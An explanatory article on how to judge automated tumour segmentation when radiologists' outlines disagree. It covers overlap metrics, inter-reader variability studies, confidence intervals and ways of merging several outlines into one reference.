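# Judging automated tumour segmentation when radiologists disagree about the outline

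## What an overlap score against a human outline measures

Tumour segmentation means marking which parts of a medical scan belong to a tumour. Radiotherapy planners need the outline to aim the dose, and oncologists use the volume inside it to judge how far a disease has spread or whether a treatment works. Drawing outlines by hand takes a lot of time, so researchers train programs called models, today almost always neural networks, to draw them. They test a model by comparing its outline with one that a person drew on the same scan. That person, usually a radiologist, is called the reader, and the outline they drew is called the reference.

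A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, and each slice is a grid of brightness values. Because a slice has thickness, each value belongs to a small box of tissue, called a voxel. Voxels are seldom cubes. *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* (Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues, 2018) used CT scans whose standard voxel measured 0.976 by 0.976 by 2.5 mm. *Multi-Reference Evaluation of Deep Learning Tumour Segmentation in Multi-Sequence Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma MRI* (Pandilova, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) studied a cancer of the upper throat on scans with a median spacing of 0.43 mm within a slice but 5.5 mm between slices. At that spacing, a tumour 2 cm tall appears on about four slices. Segmenting a tumour means deciding, for every voxel, whether it is part of the tumour. The voxels marked yes form the mask, and the outline is the edge of the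 mask.

### Overlap, distance and volume

The usual measure of agreement between two masks A and B is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the volume of A, and A ∩ B is the part that both masks share. The score is 0 when they share nothing and 1 when they are identical. Kataria, Sabin and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models but Does Not Certify Patient-Level Tumor Burden*, write it in a second form that is often easier to think with:

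Dice = 1 − (FP + FN) / (P + R)

P and R are the volumes of the prediction and the reference, FP (false positive) is the volume that only the prediction includes, and FN (false negative) is the volume that only the reference includes. So the score depends on the number of disputed voxels relative to the combined size of the two masks, not on where those voxels lie. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) shows two predictions that follow a structure's boundary quite differently but get the same Dice score.

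Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, or intersection over union, which divides the shared volume by the volume that lies in either mask. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives the conversions as Jaccard = Dice / (2 − Dice) and Dice = 2 × Jaccard / (1 + Jaccard). The two scores rank models in the same order in most applications, so there is no value in combining them. A Dice score of 0.80 is equivalent to a Jaccard index of 0.67, so results from two papers can't be compared directly if one reports Dice and the other Jaccard.

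Two other measures are based on the boundary. Surface Dice is the share of the two outlines' combined surface area that lies within a chosen tolerance of the other outline. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. A single stray pixel in the reference can therefore change the Hausdorff distance a lot, so many studies use the 95th percentile of the distances instead. Nikolov and colleagues, who introduced surface Dice, set the tolerance for each organ from the distances between different oncologists' outlines, and *USE-Evaluator* (2022) suggests the same approach. Surface Dice can thus allow for some human disagreement, which the ordinary Dice score does not.

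The Dice score also does not measure tumour volume, which may be what the doctor wants to know. The error in volume is FP − FN, so tissue that a model wrongly adds in one place can cancel tumour that it misses in another. Kataria and colleagues compared the two measures on whole-body PET scans, which show where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. With illustrative cut-offs of 0.80 for the Dice score and 25% for volume error, the model's outlines for 82 of 489 patients met one cut-off but not the other. The model completely missed 54.9% of lesions under 15 mm, yet the median error from missed lesions was only 0.3% of the reference tumour volume. An earlier stage of the model's training had included these scans, so its results are probably better than they would be on new ones, but the two measures still disagreed.

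### Why small tumours score lower

Dividing by the size of the masks makes the Dice score depend on how big the tumour is. Suppose the reference is a sphere of radius a, and the prediction is a sphere of radius b with the same centre that runs 1 mm inside it everywhere. The smaller sphere is also the overlap, and the constant 4π/3 cancels, which leaves

Dice = 2b³ / (a³ + b³)

| Reference radius | Predicted radius | Reference volume | Dice score |
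|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 4 mm | 0.5 cm³ | 0.68 |
| 10 mm | 9 mm | 4.2 cm³ | 0.84 |
| 30 mm | 29 mm | 113 cm³ | 0.95 |

The error is 1 mm in every row. A uniform gap of d lowers the score by about 3d/(2a), where a is the tumour's radius, as long as the gap is small compared with the radius. A model that draws small tumours slightly too large also scores higher than one that draws them too small by the same distance. Against the 5 mm reference, a prediction that runs 1 mm outside scores 0.73, while one that runs 1 mm inside scores 0.68.

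Many real lesions sit near the top row. In *TriALS*, a benchmark for liver lesions on CT, Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) report a median lesion volume of 556 mm³ for their Egyptian patients, which is the volume of a sphere of about 5 mm radius. Normal anatomy runs into the same problem. *Continuous Dice Coefficient* (2019) reports a Dice score of 0.66 for a brain nucleus of roughly 4 by 6 by 8 mm and puts it down to the large share of voxels on its surface. (A block of 4 by 6 by 8 voxels has 144 of its 192 voxels on the outside.)

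Pandilova and colleagues found the same pattern in tumours. Their model's median Dice score was 0.675 on the smallest quarter of tumours and 0.764 on the largest quarter. Geometry probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since small tumours may also be harder to see. Even so, a Dice score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the tumours were.

### From many scans to one headline number

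A benchmark averages many such scores into one figure for each model. Its organisers collect scans, ask readers to outline the tumours, and hold some scans back as a test set. They then run each competing model on the test set and score every prediction against the reference.

BraTS is a long-running series of competitions on brain tumours. In its 2025 contest on glioma, a common type of brain tumour, the organisers ran the models themselves, and the teams saw neither the test scans nor the reference outlines. *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* (2026) describes the entry that came second, with a mean Dice score of 0.83 across four regions, including the whole tumour and the cavity left by surgery. BraTS computes the score lesion by lesion, so a small lesion counts as much as a large one.

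Defensible ways of summarising the same predictions against the same outlines can give different overlap scores. The best model in *TriALS* averaged 0.721 on 17 scans from one Chinese hospital, 0.791 on 28 scans from Egypt and 0.750 on 25 scans from a second Chinese hospital. Elbatel and colleagues report 0.754, the mean of those three figures. Counting every patient equally would give 0.759, and the median patient scored 0.83. Elbatel and colleagues also computed a global Dice score, which pools the voxels of all patients before dividing. It was consistently higher than the per-patient score because large lesions outweigh the failures on small ones.

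### No answer key in the scan

An expert's outline of a tumour may not match the tumour itself, and a scan seldom lets anyone check. The discussion so far has taken the outline as given, as does much of the literature. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), for example, defines the Dice score as the overlap between the model's mask and the "actual area annotated by experts".

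One reason is that a voxel holds a single value. If the edge of the tumour runs through it, that value blends tumour and healthy tissue, and somebody has to decide whether to count the voxel as tumour. Some tumours have no sharp edge because their cells thin out gradually into the tissue around them. Others are invisible on some types of scan. For *TriALS*, radiologists outlined liver lesions both on plain CT and on CT with a contrast agent, an injected substance that makes many lesions stand out. In the Egyptian patients, the outlines that drew on all the scans enclosed 45% more tumour than those from plain CT alone. Examining tissue under a microscope could settle the question for some patients, but only after an operation, and tissue changes shape once removed, so aligning it with the scan introduces new errors.

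People produce a reference outline by following a procedure. For the "ground truth" of Nikolov and colleagues, one radiographer drew the outline, a second reviewed it, and a specialist oncologist made the final decision. *Training the next generation of physicians for artificial intelligence-assisted clinical neuroradiology* (2025) reports that, for BraTS 2025, neuroradiologists with over ten years of experience outlined tumours from scratch, did so again after seven days so that they would not remember the first attempt, and then twice corrected a model's outline. Other organisers merge several readers' outlines into a consensus reference.

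Procedures of this kind catch slips and probably narrow the disagreement, but the result is still a judgement. In *Approaching Peak Ground Truth*, Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023) point out that trained experts make both random and systematic errors, and conclude that nobody should regard expert annotations as ground truth, even though the field often calls them the gold standard.

### Two readers and 1,200 voxels

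To see how reader disagreement affects the score, imagine a tumour with 800 core voxels that every reader marks, surrounded by 400 border voxels. Each reader marks each border voxel with probability 0.7, independently of the other readers and voxels. The readers are all careful and have the same habits, so they disagree only because the border is ambiguous.

Each reader's outline has an expected size of 800 + 400 × 0.7 = 1,080 voxels. Two readers both mark a given border voxel with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so they are expected to share 400 × 0.49 = 196 border voxels on top of the core. The expected Dice score between them is

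2 × (800 + 196) / (1,080 + 1,080) = 1,992 / 2,160 = 0.922

The second form of the formula gives the same answer. The probability that exactly one of the two readers marks a given border voxel is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so on average they disagree on 168 of the 400 border voxels, and 1 − 168 / 2,160 is again 0.922. The Jaccard index would be 0.856. The calculation divides one expected value by another instead of taking the expected value of the ratio, but with 400 border voxels the difference is below 0.0001. The score of any particular pair of readers is typically within about 0.005 of the expected score.

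The example leaves out several features of real data, such as some readers consistently drawing larger outlines than others. If one reader marks each border voxel with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, their outlines still total 2,160 voxels on average, but the expected overlap drops to 980 voxels and the score to 0.907.

Errors in neighbouring voxels are also correlated, because a reader draws a line rather than deciding on each voxel separately. In the extreme case, each reader includes the whole border with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves all of it out. The average score between two readers barely changes, to 0.916, but any given pair scores either 1, if they make the same choice, or 0.80, if they differ.

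Missed lesions are the most serious omission. When two radiologists independently outlined liver lesions for *TriALS*, their mean Dice score over 16 contrast-enhanced scans was 0.742, with a standard deviation of 0.443. Elbatel and colleagues explain that the spread is so wide because the two either agreed almost perfectly or disagreed about whether there was a lesion at all, which gives a score of 0. Uncertainty about the border would not produce that pattern.

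### Two assumptions behind the number

Pandilova and colleagues name two assumptions that people usually leave unstated when they report a Dice score. The first is that the reference is a fixed target, so a higher score means a better model. The second is that any shortfall from 1.0 is entirely model error.

When two competent readers disagree about whether to include a tumour's border, a model's overlap score depends on whose outline is used. A model that marks all 1,200 voxels scores 1.00 against the reader who includes the border and 0.80 against the reader who leaves it out, for the same output. If a benchmark uses the second reader's outline, a rival model that marks only the core will rank higher, and that reader's preference about borders will look like a difference in model quality.

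The second assumption fails even in the simple version. Two equally good readers score 0.922 against each other, so a third such reader, scored in place of a model, would also fall 0.078 short of 1.0, and none of that shortfall would come from mistakes. Reinke and colleagues therefore advise comparing any score with the variability between readers before calling it good or bad. Kofler and colleagues also argue that past some point a higher score is no longer an improvement, because a model can only match an imperfect outline perfectly by reproducing its errors. Their argument is theoretical, with a curve that they sketched rather than measured, and the turning point will differ from task to task. Still, 1.0 seems to be the wrong target when the readers themselves do not reach it.

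## Measuring how much radiologists disagree

Researchers must measure how much readers disagree before they can compare a model's score with that disagreement. Most groups cannot afford to have several people outline every scan, so they rely on a double-read subset, the part of a dataset that two or more readers outline independently. Inter-reader agreement is the average Dice score between different readers' outlines of the same tumour.

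### Setting up a double-read subset

Aktas, Sen Tasci and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Multicenter Validation of Foundation Model Adaptation for Automated Pancreatic Tumor Delineation*, for which they collected 500 CT scans of pancreatic cancer. One of two abdominal radiologists outlined each tumour, and a senior colleague reviewed the outline and corrected it where necessary. To measure agreement, both radiologists outlined the tumours in 30 scans, chosen at random from those neither had yet outlined. The mean Dice score between their outlines was 0.742. The second outlines were used only for this measurement and not in the reference.

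The choice of scans can change the measured agreement considerably. Mitoi, Mititelu and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Observer Reproducibility of [18F]FDG PET/CT Radiomic Features in Primary Breast Carcinoma*, had two nuclear medicine physicians outline breast tumours in 42 patients. The mean Dice score was 0.847 overall, but 0.777 for the ten tumours under 5 cm³ and 0.902 for the eight above 50 cm³. A subset of large tumours would have made the same two physicians look much more consistent. Choosing scans at random avoids this on average, but with only 20 or so, it is safer to fix in advance how many come from each size group. *A peri-tumoral TREM2-high myeloid state, myeloid continuum polarization, and white matter disconnection*, a study of glioma patients, used a stratified random sample of this kind and set its pass mark, a mean Dice score of 0.85, before the reading began. The two readers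 reached 0.89 on 20 patients.

Readers can easily lose their independence when they see someone else's outline. Piqeur, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary approach to target volume delineation in locally recurrent rectal cancer*, asked eight radiologists to outline tumours in 14 patients whose rectal cancer had come back. Radiation oncologists, the doctors who plan radiotherapy, then outlined the same patients' tumours, some with the radiologists' outlines in view. In one patient, all eight radiologists missed a second lesion. All five oncologists who worked without the radiologists' outlines marked it, but four of the six who had seen them left it out. The radiologists' perfect agreement about that lesion also shows that readers can agree and still be wrong. Giving readers a model's outline to correct carries a similar risk of influencing them.

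The subset should also be outlined by the same people, using the same procedure, as the full reference set. In *Pretreatment Prediction of Tumor Recurrence in Breast Cancer After Neoadjuvant Systemic Therapy* (Tsai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists separately outlined 20 randomly chosen breast tumours on CT, and their outlines had a mean Dice score of 0.86. Any case below 0.7 went to a third, more senior radiologist. A trainee then outlined all 237 tumours in the dataset, and the two radiologists confirmed each outline together. The 0.86 therefore measures agreement between radiologists working separately, not the variability of outlines drawn by a trainee and confirmed jointly.

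Readers also need written instructions, because they can disagree about what to include in the outline even when they see the same thing on the scan. Piqeur and colleagues had no guidelines to give their readers. One of the recurrent tumours lay inside an abscess, and four radiologists outlined the whole abscess while the other four outlined only the tumour, a difference that one sentence of instructions could have settled.

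The nearest thing to an official standard is *Standardised lesion segmentation for imaging biomarker quantitation* (deSouza, van der Lugt and colleagues, 2022). The European Society of Radiology (ESR) and the EORTC, a European organisation that runs cancer trials, issued it jointly. The organisers surveyed specialists in four rounds, starting with 58 respondents, and recommended anything that at least 75% supported. The specialists wanted a reference to come from several trained readers, or from trained readers combined with an automated method. They wanted each reader to train on 10 to 40 datasets and then score above 0.7 against the reference. Only 68% supported a threshold of 0.8. The specialists saw no need for readers to have board certification or long experience.

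These are expert opinions, and no experiment stands behind the 0.7. The two pancreas radiologists, at 0.742 against each other, would barely clear it.

### How many readers

Measuring disagreement requires at least two radiologists, and many groups use only two. A 2019 experiment with eleven radiologists at Hadassah Hebrew University Medical Center in Jerusalem showed that a pair can miss much of the disagreement. The radiologists drew 3,193 contours on 490 CT slices, including 896 of liver tumours and 1,085 of lung tumours. That is about 6.5 contours per slice, so not every radiologist can have outlined every slice. Between two radiologists, the mean overlap variability was 17.8% for liver tumours, 20.8% for lung tumours and 8.8% for kidneys, which have a much clearer edge. For two radiologists picked at random, the mean ranged from 5% to 57%.

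These percentages can't be converted to Dice scores without knowing how they were defined. A figure of 17.8% corresponds to a Dice score of 0.90 if it is one minus the Jaccard index, but 0.82 if it is one minus the Dice score.

On average, two readers captured 37% of the variability among all the radiologists, three captured 53% and five captured 72%. Eight readers captured 75% to 94%. The total variability can be pictured as all the tissue that some of the eleven radiologists include and others leave out. If one radiologist disagrees with the other ten about a voxel, a pair of readers reveals the dispute only if it includes that radiologist, as 2 in 11 pairs (18%) do. Even when the eleven split five to six, only 55% of pairs disagree. In Jerusalem, 38.5% of the non-agreement came from a single radiologist differing from the rest, which helps to explain why pairs captured so little of the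 variability.

A group can estimate the average disagreement from two readers, because the expected disagreement between two randomly chosen readers is the same however many it hires. But two readers cannot show the full width of the disputed zone, or reveal a habit that they share and other radiologists lack. With money for 100 outlines, two readers on 50 scans will generally give a more precise average, while five readers on 20 scans will show more of the range of outlines. A benchmark that will use the individual outlines as alternative references probably needs the five-reader design.

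*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, a study of pelvic CT scans, used five radiation oncologists because of the Jerusalem result. Five readers form n(n − 1)/2 = 10 pairs, so the investigators saved computing by comparing each oncologist with one merged outline instead. They warn that the result is on a different scale from a comparison of two single outlines. In the earlier example of 800 core and 400 border voxels, one reader scores 0.922 against another, but 0.947 against an outline of all 1,200 voxels, which is roughly what a vote among many such readers would produce. Anyone quoting an inter-reader figure should therefore say which comparison it came from.

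Experience made no statistically detectable difference among the Jerusalem radiologists. With eleven people, only a large effect would have shown up, so this is weak evidence that experience is irrelevant, though it fits the European preference for training over certificates. The small number of patients is another limit. *Automatic segmentation variability estimation*, a companion paper from the same group, reports 2,835 outlines by eleven radiologists but only 18 CT scans. Neighbouring slices of one tumour tend to be difficult in the same ways, so thousands of outlines can represent very few independent cases.

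### Recent figures and why they differ

Several more sources give comparable numbers. *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy* (Moran, Poole and Barrett, 2025) reviews a study in which seven imaging specialists outlined lung tumours in 25 patients. *From imaging heterogeneity to clinical decision* covers lung cancer on PET, and *A deep learning model based on multiphase DCE-MRI for preoperative prediction* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers breast cancer on MRI. The highest figure comes from *Assessment of algorithmic performance in PET-CT segmentation of solitary lung tumors* (Le, Szabó and colleagues, 2026).

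| Tumour and scan | Cases | Readers | Dice score between readers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas, CT | 30 | 2 | 0.742 | Aktas and colleagues |
| Lung, radiotherapy target | 25 | 7 | 0.84 | Moran and colleagues |
| Breast, PET/CT | 42 | 2 | 0.847 | Mitoi and colleagues |
| Breast, CT | 20 | 2 | 0.86 | Tsai and colleagues |
| Glioma | 20 | 2 | 0.89 | *A peri-tumoral TREM2-high myeloid state, myeloid continuum polarization, and white matter disconnection* |
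| Lung, PET | 15 | 2 | 0.89 (median) | *From imaging heterogeneity to clinical decision* |
| Breast, MRI | 30 | 2 | 0.91 | Fu and colleagues |
| Lung, PET-CT | 43 | 2 | 0.917 | Le and colleagues |

Breast cancer appears three times with three different scores, and lung cancer also appears three times, so these scores don't rank tumours by difficulty. Tumour size explains part of the spread, as the breast PET/CT figures showed. Blurred margins matter at least as much. In deSouza and colleagues' example of two lesions around the eye, two readers reached 0.97 on the well-defined lesion and 0.5 on the poorly defined one.

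The type of scan determines how visible the margin is. On CT, a lung tumour that touches the structures in the middle of the chest can look almost as bright as its surroundings, and Moran and colleagues give this as one reason why lung targets are harder to outline than those at other sites. On PET, the same tumour may stand out brightly. But PET voxels are coarse. In the breast study they measured about 2.7 by 2.7 by 3.3 mm, and six of the 42 tumours filled fewer than 100 voxels.

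Instructions and software can raise agreement without making the outlines more accurate. In the PET study with 15 cases, both readers followed a protocol that placed the tumour's edge at a fixed tracer uptake of 2.5. This threshold determines most of the edge, leaving the readers to exclude dead tissue and normal organs that also take up the tracer. The physicians in the breast PET/CT study likewise began from an automatic threshold and corrected the result by hand. High agreement then shows that people can apply the rule consistently, but it is little evidence that the tumour ends where uptake is 2.5.

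An older experiment measured how software affects agreement between readers. In *Interobserver variability in identification of breast tumors in MRI* (2016), four readers drew boxes around the tumours of 50 patients, and the boxes had a mean Dice score of 0.60. When a program traced the tumour from each reader's box, the mean rose to 0.77. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, which reviews earlier studies, finds the most consistent gains for organs with clear boundaries, such as the lungs and bladder, where readers needed the least help.

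### Where the edge lies, and whether it is tumour at all

A mean Dice score mixes two kinds of disagreement that need different remedies. deSouza and colleagues distinguish identifying a lesion from delineating it. Readers who disagree about identification have reached different diagnoses, whereas those who disagree about delineation place the edge a few millimetres apart.

A mean score can mislead when it mixes scans with no overlap and scans with almost complete overlap, as seems to happen in the liver scans of Elbatel and colleagues. Four scans at 0 and twelve at 0.99 would give their mean of 0.742 and standard deviation of 0.443, though the real scores may differ somewhat. The two pancreas radiologists also had a mean of 0.742, but apparently for a different reason. Their surface Dice score was 0.923 with a tolerance of 5 mm, so they mostly drew the edge in roughly the same place, although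 5 mm is generous even for tumours that averaged about 5 cm across. A model's score of 0.74 would therefore mean something quite different on each dataset.

The recurrent rectal cancers include a clear case of the second kind. Eight radiologists' outlines for one patient varied widely because some called a second lesion tumour and others called it benign. Once Piqeur and colleagues disregarded that lesion, the remaining variation looked small. Their abscess case falls somewhere in between, since everyone saw the same thing but disagreed about what the outline should contain. The dead centre of a large tumour raises the same problem. deSouza and colleagues show a lung cancer outlined with and without its dead centre, and prefer to exclude the centre when the aim is to measure living tumour.

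A benchmark can separate disagreement about which lesions are present from disagreement about their outlines by reporting how many lesions both readers marked and how many only one did, and then giving the Dice score for the shared lesions alone. It also helps to have radiologists review the scans with low scores and record the reason, as a panel did in the 2016 breast study for every case below 0.8.

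Selection criteria can also remove one kind of disagreement before anyone measures it. Mitoi and colleagues excluded tumours that were invisible on PET and analysed one lesion per patient. Their lowest Dice score was 0.607, so the outlines overlapped in every patient. Their 0.847 is a fair figure for agreement about edges, but it doesn't measure how often readers would disagree about whether a spot is cancer.

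### Why volumes can correlate almost perfectly and still differ

Many papers support their outlines with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of tumour volume, often above 0.95. In simplified form it is

ICC = variance between tumours / (variance between tumours + variance between readings of the same tumour)

An intraclass correlation coefficient near 1 means that the differences between readings are small compared with the differences between patients. Limits of agreement are more practical because they estimate how far apart two readers' volumes for one tumour will be. They extend 1.96 standard deviations of the differences on either side of the mean difference, and should contain about 95% of differences.

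Suppose each reading of a tumour's volume has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 cm³. In a hospital where true tumour volumes have a standard deviation of 50 cm³, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 2,500 / 2,525 = 0.99. In a hospital where true volumes have a standard deviation of 10 cm³, the ICC is 100 / 125 = 0.80, even though the readers are equally good. The difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × 5 = 7.1 cm³ in both hospitals, so the 95% limits of agreement are ±13.9 cm³ in both. For a 20 cm³ tumour, those limits are about 69% of the volume in either direction, even at the hospital with an ICC of 0.99.

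Real datasets show this pattern because tumours vary so much in size. The breast tumours on PET/CT ranged from 0.8 to 220 cm³, and the ICC for volume was 0.978 although the mean Dice score was only 0.847. Pandilova and colleagues report ICCs of 0.986 to 0.995 for volume, with limits of agreement of roughly −18% to +16%. In *Unsupervised semi-automated MRI segmentation detects cortical lesion expansion*, which concerns brain injuries rather than tumours, three raters had an ICC of 0.98, but mean Dice scores between pairs were only 0.75 to 0.82. One of those raters drew lesions 1.44 mL larger on average than another, a systematic difference that limits of agreement show but a high ICC tends to hide.

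A small average difference between readers does not guarantee that they agree on individual cases. *Assessing the reliability of Response Evaluation Criteria In Solid Tumors (RECIST)*, a systematic review, includes a study of brain metastases in which readers' volumes differed by at most 0.3% on average, but the limits of agreement were more than ±21%.

Volume also ignores position, so radiologists can have a near-perfect ICC for volume even when their outlines overlap poorly. In *Manual versus semiautomatic segmentation of soft-tissue sarcomas on magnetic resonance imaging*, two radiologists had an ICC of 0.9976 for volume, but their Dice score was as low as 0.781 on one tumour.

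A high correlation between readers' tumour volumes gives no assurance that they will agree on whether a tumour has grown or shrunk. Subtracting the earlier volume from the later one removes much of the variation between patients and combines the errors of both readings. *Image registration improves inter-reader agreement of objective response in CT assessment* examined pancreatic tumours before and after treatment, using the concordance correlation, which is closely related to the ICC. For the percentage change in tumour volume, it was 0.54 among junior readers, 0.52 among senior readers and 0.02 when all readers were pooled.

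### How precisely a few scans fix the average

Double-read subsets commonly contain 15 patients. The PET study with the fixed threshold used 15, and so did *Early Prediction of Volumetric Progression in Sellar–Parasellar Meningiomas Using Delta Radiomics*, where they made up 27.8% of the cohort. The precision of conclusions about future patients depends on the number of double-read scans and how much their scores vary, and hardly at all on the share of the dataset they make up.

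El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, set out the calculation for a model's mean Dice score, and it works equally well for agreement between readers. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of scans. For a small sample, the 95% confidence interval uses Student's t distribution in place of the usual 1.96. With 15 scans and a standard deviation of 0.10,

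2.145 × 0.10 / √15 = 0.055

A mean of 0.85 measured on 15 scans is therefore compatible with a true mean anywhere from about 0.795 to 0.905, which includes five of the eight figures in the table above. Thirty scans would narrow the margin of error to 0.037, and a hundred would narrow it to 0.020. El Jurdi and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.12 for one model's scores on brain tumours, which would widen the 15-scan margin to 0.066.

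Disagreements about whether there is a tumour make the mean score far less certain. With the liver scans' standard deviation of 0.443, 16 scans give a margin of 0.24, so the true mean could lie anywhere between about 0.51 and 0.98. The formula is less reliable when scores cluster at 0 and 1. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the patients with replacement thousands of times and measures how much the mean varies. El Jurdi and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar intervals even for small test sets, though the formula's were slightly too narrow. Of the 133 papers from 2022 on 3D segmentation that they surveyed, only 11 reported a confidence interval or a standard error.

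Five readers outlining 15 scans produce 150 pairwise scores, but these are not independent, because a hard scan lowers all ten scores for that scan. Averaging the scores within each scan and treating the 15 averages as the sample avoids a confidence interval that is too narrow. That interval still reflects only the choice of scans. Resampling patients keeps the same readers, so it cannot show how the score would change with two other radiologists.

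### When readers agree with each other more than with themselves

Repeat readings show how much of the disagreement comes from readers' own inconsistency. Intra-reader agreement is the Dice score between two outlines of one tumour that the same reader draws at different times, preferably far enough apart that the reader has forgotten the first. In the pancreas study, one radiologist outlined 30 scans again after three weeks and scored 0.838, well above the 0.742 between the two radiologists. In the glioma study, a reader outlined ten patients' tumours again after eight weeks and scored 0.93, compared with 0.89 between readers.

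Collier, Burnett and colleagues (2003), in *Assessment of consistency in contouring of normal‐tissue anatomic structures*, saw the same pattern in healthy organs. One radiotherapy planner outlined each of six CT scans five times, and five colleagues outlined each once. For the heart, discrepancies averaged 0.5 cm among the first planner's own outlines and 0.7 cm between planners.

On average, two outlines by the same reader should overlap at least as much as outlines by two different readers, if the average weights readers by the size of their outlines. Suppose one reader marks a certain voxel with probability p and another with probability q. Two outlines by the first reader share the voxel with probability p², two by the second with probability q², and one by each with probability pq. Since (p − q)² is never negative, pq is never larger than the average of p² and q². Adding up the voxels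 gives the result for whole outlines. The argument assumes that all the readings are independent and that each reader works in the same way both times.

An inconsistent reader can still agree less with their own repeat outline than with another reader's. In the earlier example, where one reader marked border voxels with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, they scored 0.907 against each other. The first would score 0.969 against a repeat of their own outline, but the second would score only 0.90. It is therefore not quite safe to treat one reader's repeat score as an upper bound on achievable agreement, as the glioma study does. In the breast MRI study, Fu and colleagues report 0.91 between readers and 0.89 between one reader's outlines made four weeks apart. With 30 scans, a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance or one slightly erratic reader.

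The lung PET-CT results are harder to dismiss. Two nuclear medicine experts outlined the 43 test tumours and later outlined them again. Their new outlines agreed with each other at 0.917, but the first expert's new outlines matched that expert's originals at only 0.852, and the second expert's at 0.75. Le and colleagues interpret these scores as good agreement and repeatability, which supports using the original outlines as the reference. However, the two self-agreement scores average 0.80, which is far below 0.917. The margin of error would be only about 0.03 for 43 scans with a standard deviation of 0.10, so one of the two assumptions has probably failed.

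The simplest explanation is that something changed between the sessions. The 0.917 score compares the two experts' new outlines with each other, while the other two scores compare each expert's new outlines with their old ones. If the software, display settings or instructions changed between sessions, both experts could have moved away from their original outlines in the same direction. The Hausdorff distances fit this fairly well, at 3.8 between the experts and 3.8 and 4.5 between each expert's old and new outlines. An outline that is slightly larger or smaller all the way round loses a lot of overlap without any point lying far from the old edge. The second session may also have been less independent than intended, for instance because both experts started from the same automatic outline or had discussed the cases. Another possibility is a file problem, such as old masks saved on a different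 voxel grid.

Anyone who finds this pattern in their own data should first check those records and confirm that the "original" outlines are what each reader drew, before any correction or merging. They can then compare the first reader's old outlines with the second reader's new ones. If that score is about as low as the first reader's agreement with themselves, the change of session probably explains the pattern. Comparing the two readers' old outlines will then show how well they agreed at the time. That last comparison matters most in the lung study, because Le and colleagues scored their models against the old outlines, but the 0.917 was measured on the new ones.

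## Combining several outlines into one reference

When a benchmark has several outlines per scan, most organisers score models against a single reference. They either use one reader's outline or build a consensus reference, which combines several outlines into one by a vote, a statistical estimate or a discussion. These methods produce references of different sizes from the same outlines, so the choice of method can change a model's score even when its output is the same.

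### Letting one reader decide

An index annotator is the one reader whose outlines serve as the reference. This takes the least work, because each scan needs only one outline. The outlines also reflect the same drawing habits on every scan, and a radiologist actually drew each one, whereas merged outlines can have ragged edges or stray fragments that nobody would draw.

The drawback is that one person's habits then define the tumour. In the running example of 800 core and 400 border voxels, a typical reader marks each border voxel with probability 0.7. This reader would score 0.939 against an index annotator whose probability is 0.9, but only 0.904 against one whose probability is 0.5. If the index annotator overlooks a lesion, every model that finds it gets a lower score. A double-read subset at least shows how typical the index annotator is.

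### Counting the readers who marked each voxel

Three simple rules combine outlines by counting how many readers marked each voxel. The union keeps every voxel that at least one reader marked, the intersection keeps only those that all readers marked, and the majority vote keeps those that more than half marked.

Suppose three readers from the example supply the reference, and a fourth, equally good reader is scored against it. The fourth outline has an expected size of 1,080 voxels. If the reference contains each border voxel with probability r, the expected score is

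Dice = 2 × (800 + 400 × 0.7 × r) / (1,080 + 800 + 400 × r)

| Reference | r | Size of reference | Shared voxels | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection of three | 0.7³ = 0.343 | 937.2 | 896.0 | 0.888 |
| One reader | 0.7 | 1,080.0 | 996.0 | 0.922 |
| Majority vote of three | 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784 | 1,113.6 | 1,019.5 | 0.930 |
| Union of three | 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 | 1,189.2 | 1,072.4 | 0.945 |

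For the majority vote, for instance, the score is 2 × 1,019.5 / (1,080 + 1,113.6) = 0.930. The fourth reader's score varies by 0.057 across the four references, with no change in the outline. (A reader whose own outline had gone into the reference would score higher still.)

Readers score highest against the union here because they include most of the border, and this doesn't make the union a better reference. If they marked each border voxel with probability 0.3 instead, the fourth reader would score 0.928 against the intersection, 0.914 against the majority vote, 0.909 against one reader and 0.886 against the union. In both cases, the fourth reader scores higher against the majority vote than against a single reader, because the vote averages out some of the readers' independent choices.

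The choice of rule can also change which of two models scores higher. Against the majority vote, a model that marks all 1,200 voxels scores 0.963 and one that marks only the core scores 0.836. Against the intersection, the first model scores 0.877 and the second scores 0.921.

The sizes of the union and intersection also depend on the number of readers. With two readers, the expected size is 996 voxels for the intersection and 1,164 for the union. With five, the intersection shrinks to 867 and the union grows to 1,199. If some scans in a benchmark have two outlines and others have five, the references will differ in size for reasons unrelated to the tumours. One careless reader can add a stray region to the union or delete a lesion from the intersection. Still, the union may suit someone worried about missing tumour, and the intersection may suit someone who wants to sample only tissue that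 is almost certainly tumour.

A majority vote can override one outlying outline if there are at least three readers. With two, a majority requires both, so the vote gives the intersection of their outlines. Any even number of readers can produce ties, and the organisers need to publish how they settled them.

Majority voting also has a problem when readers disagree about whether a lesion exists. Suppose three of five readers mark a lesion and the other two see nothing. A majority vote among all five keeps only the voxels that all three marked, about 937 in the example, while a majority vote among the three who saw the lesion keeps about 1,114. It therefore seems better to vote first on whether the lesion exists, and then merge the outlines of the readers who drew it.

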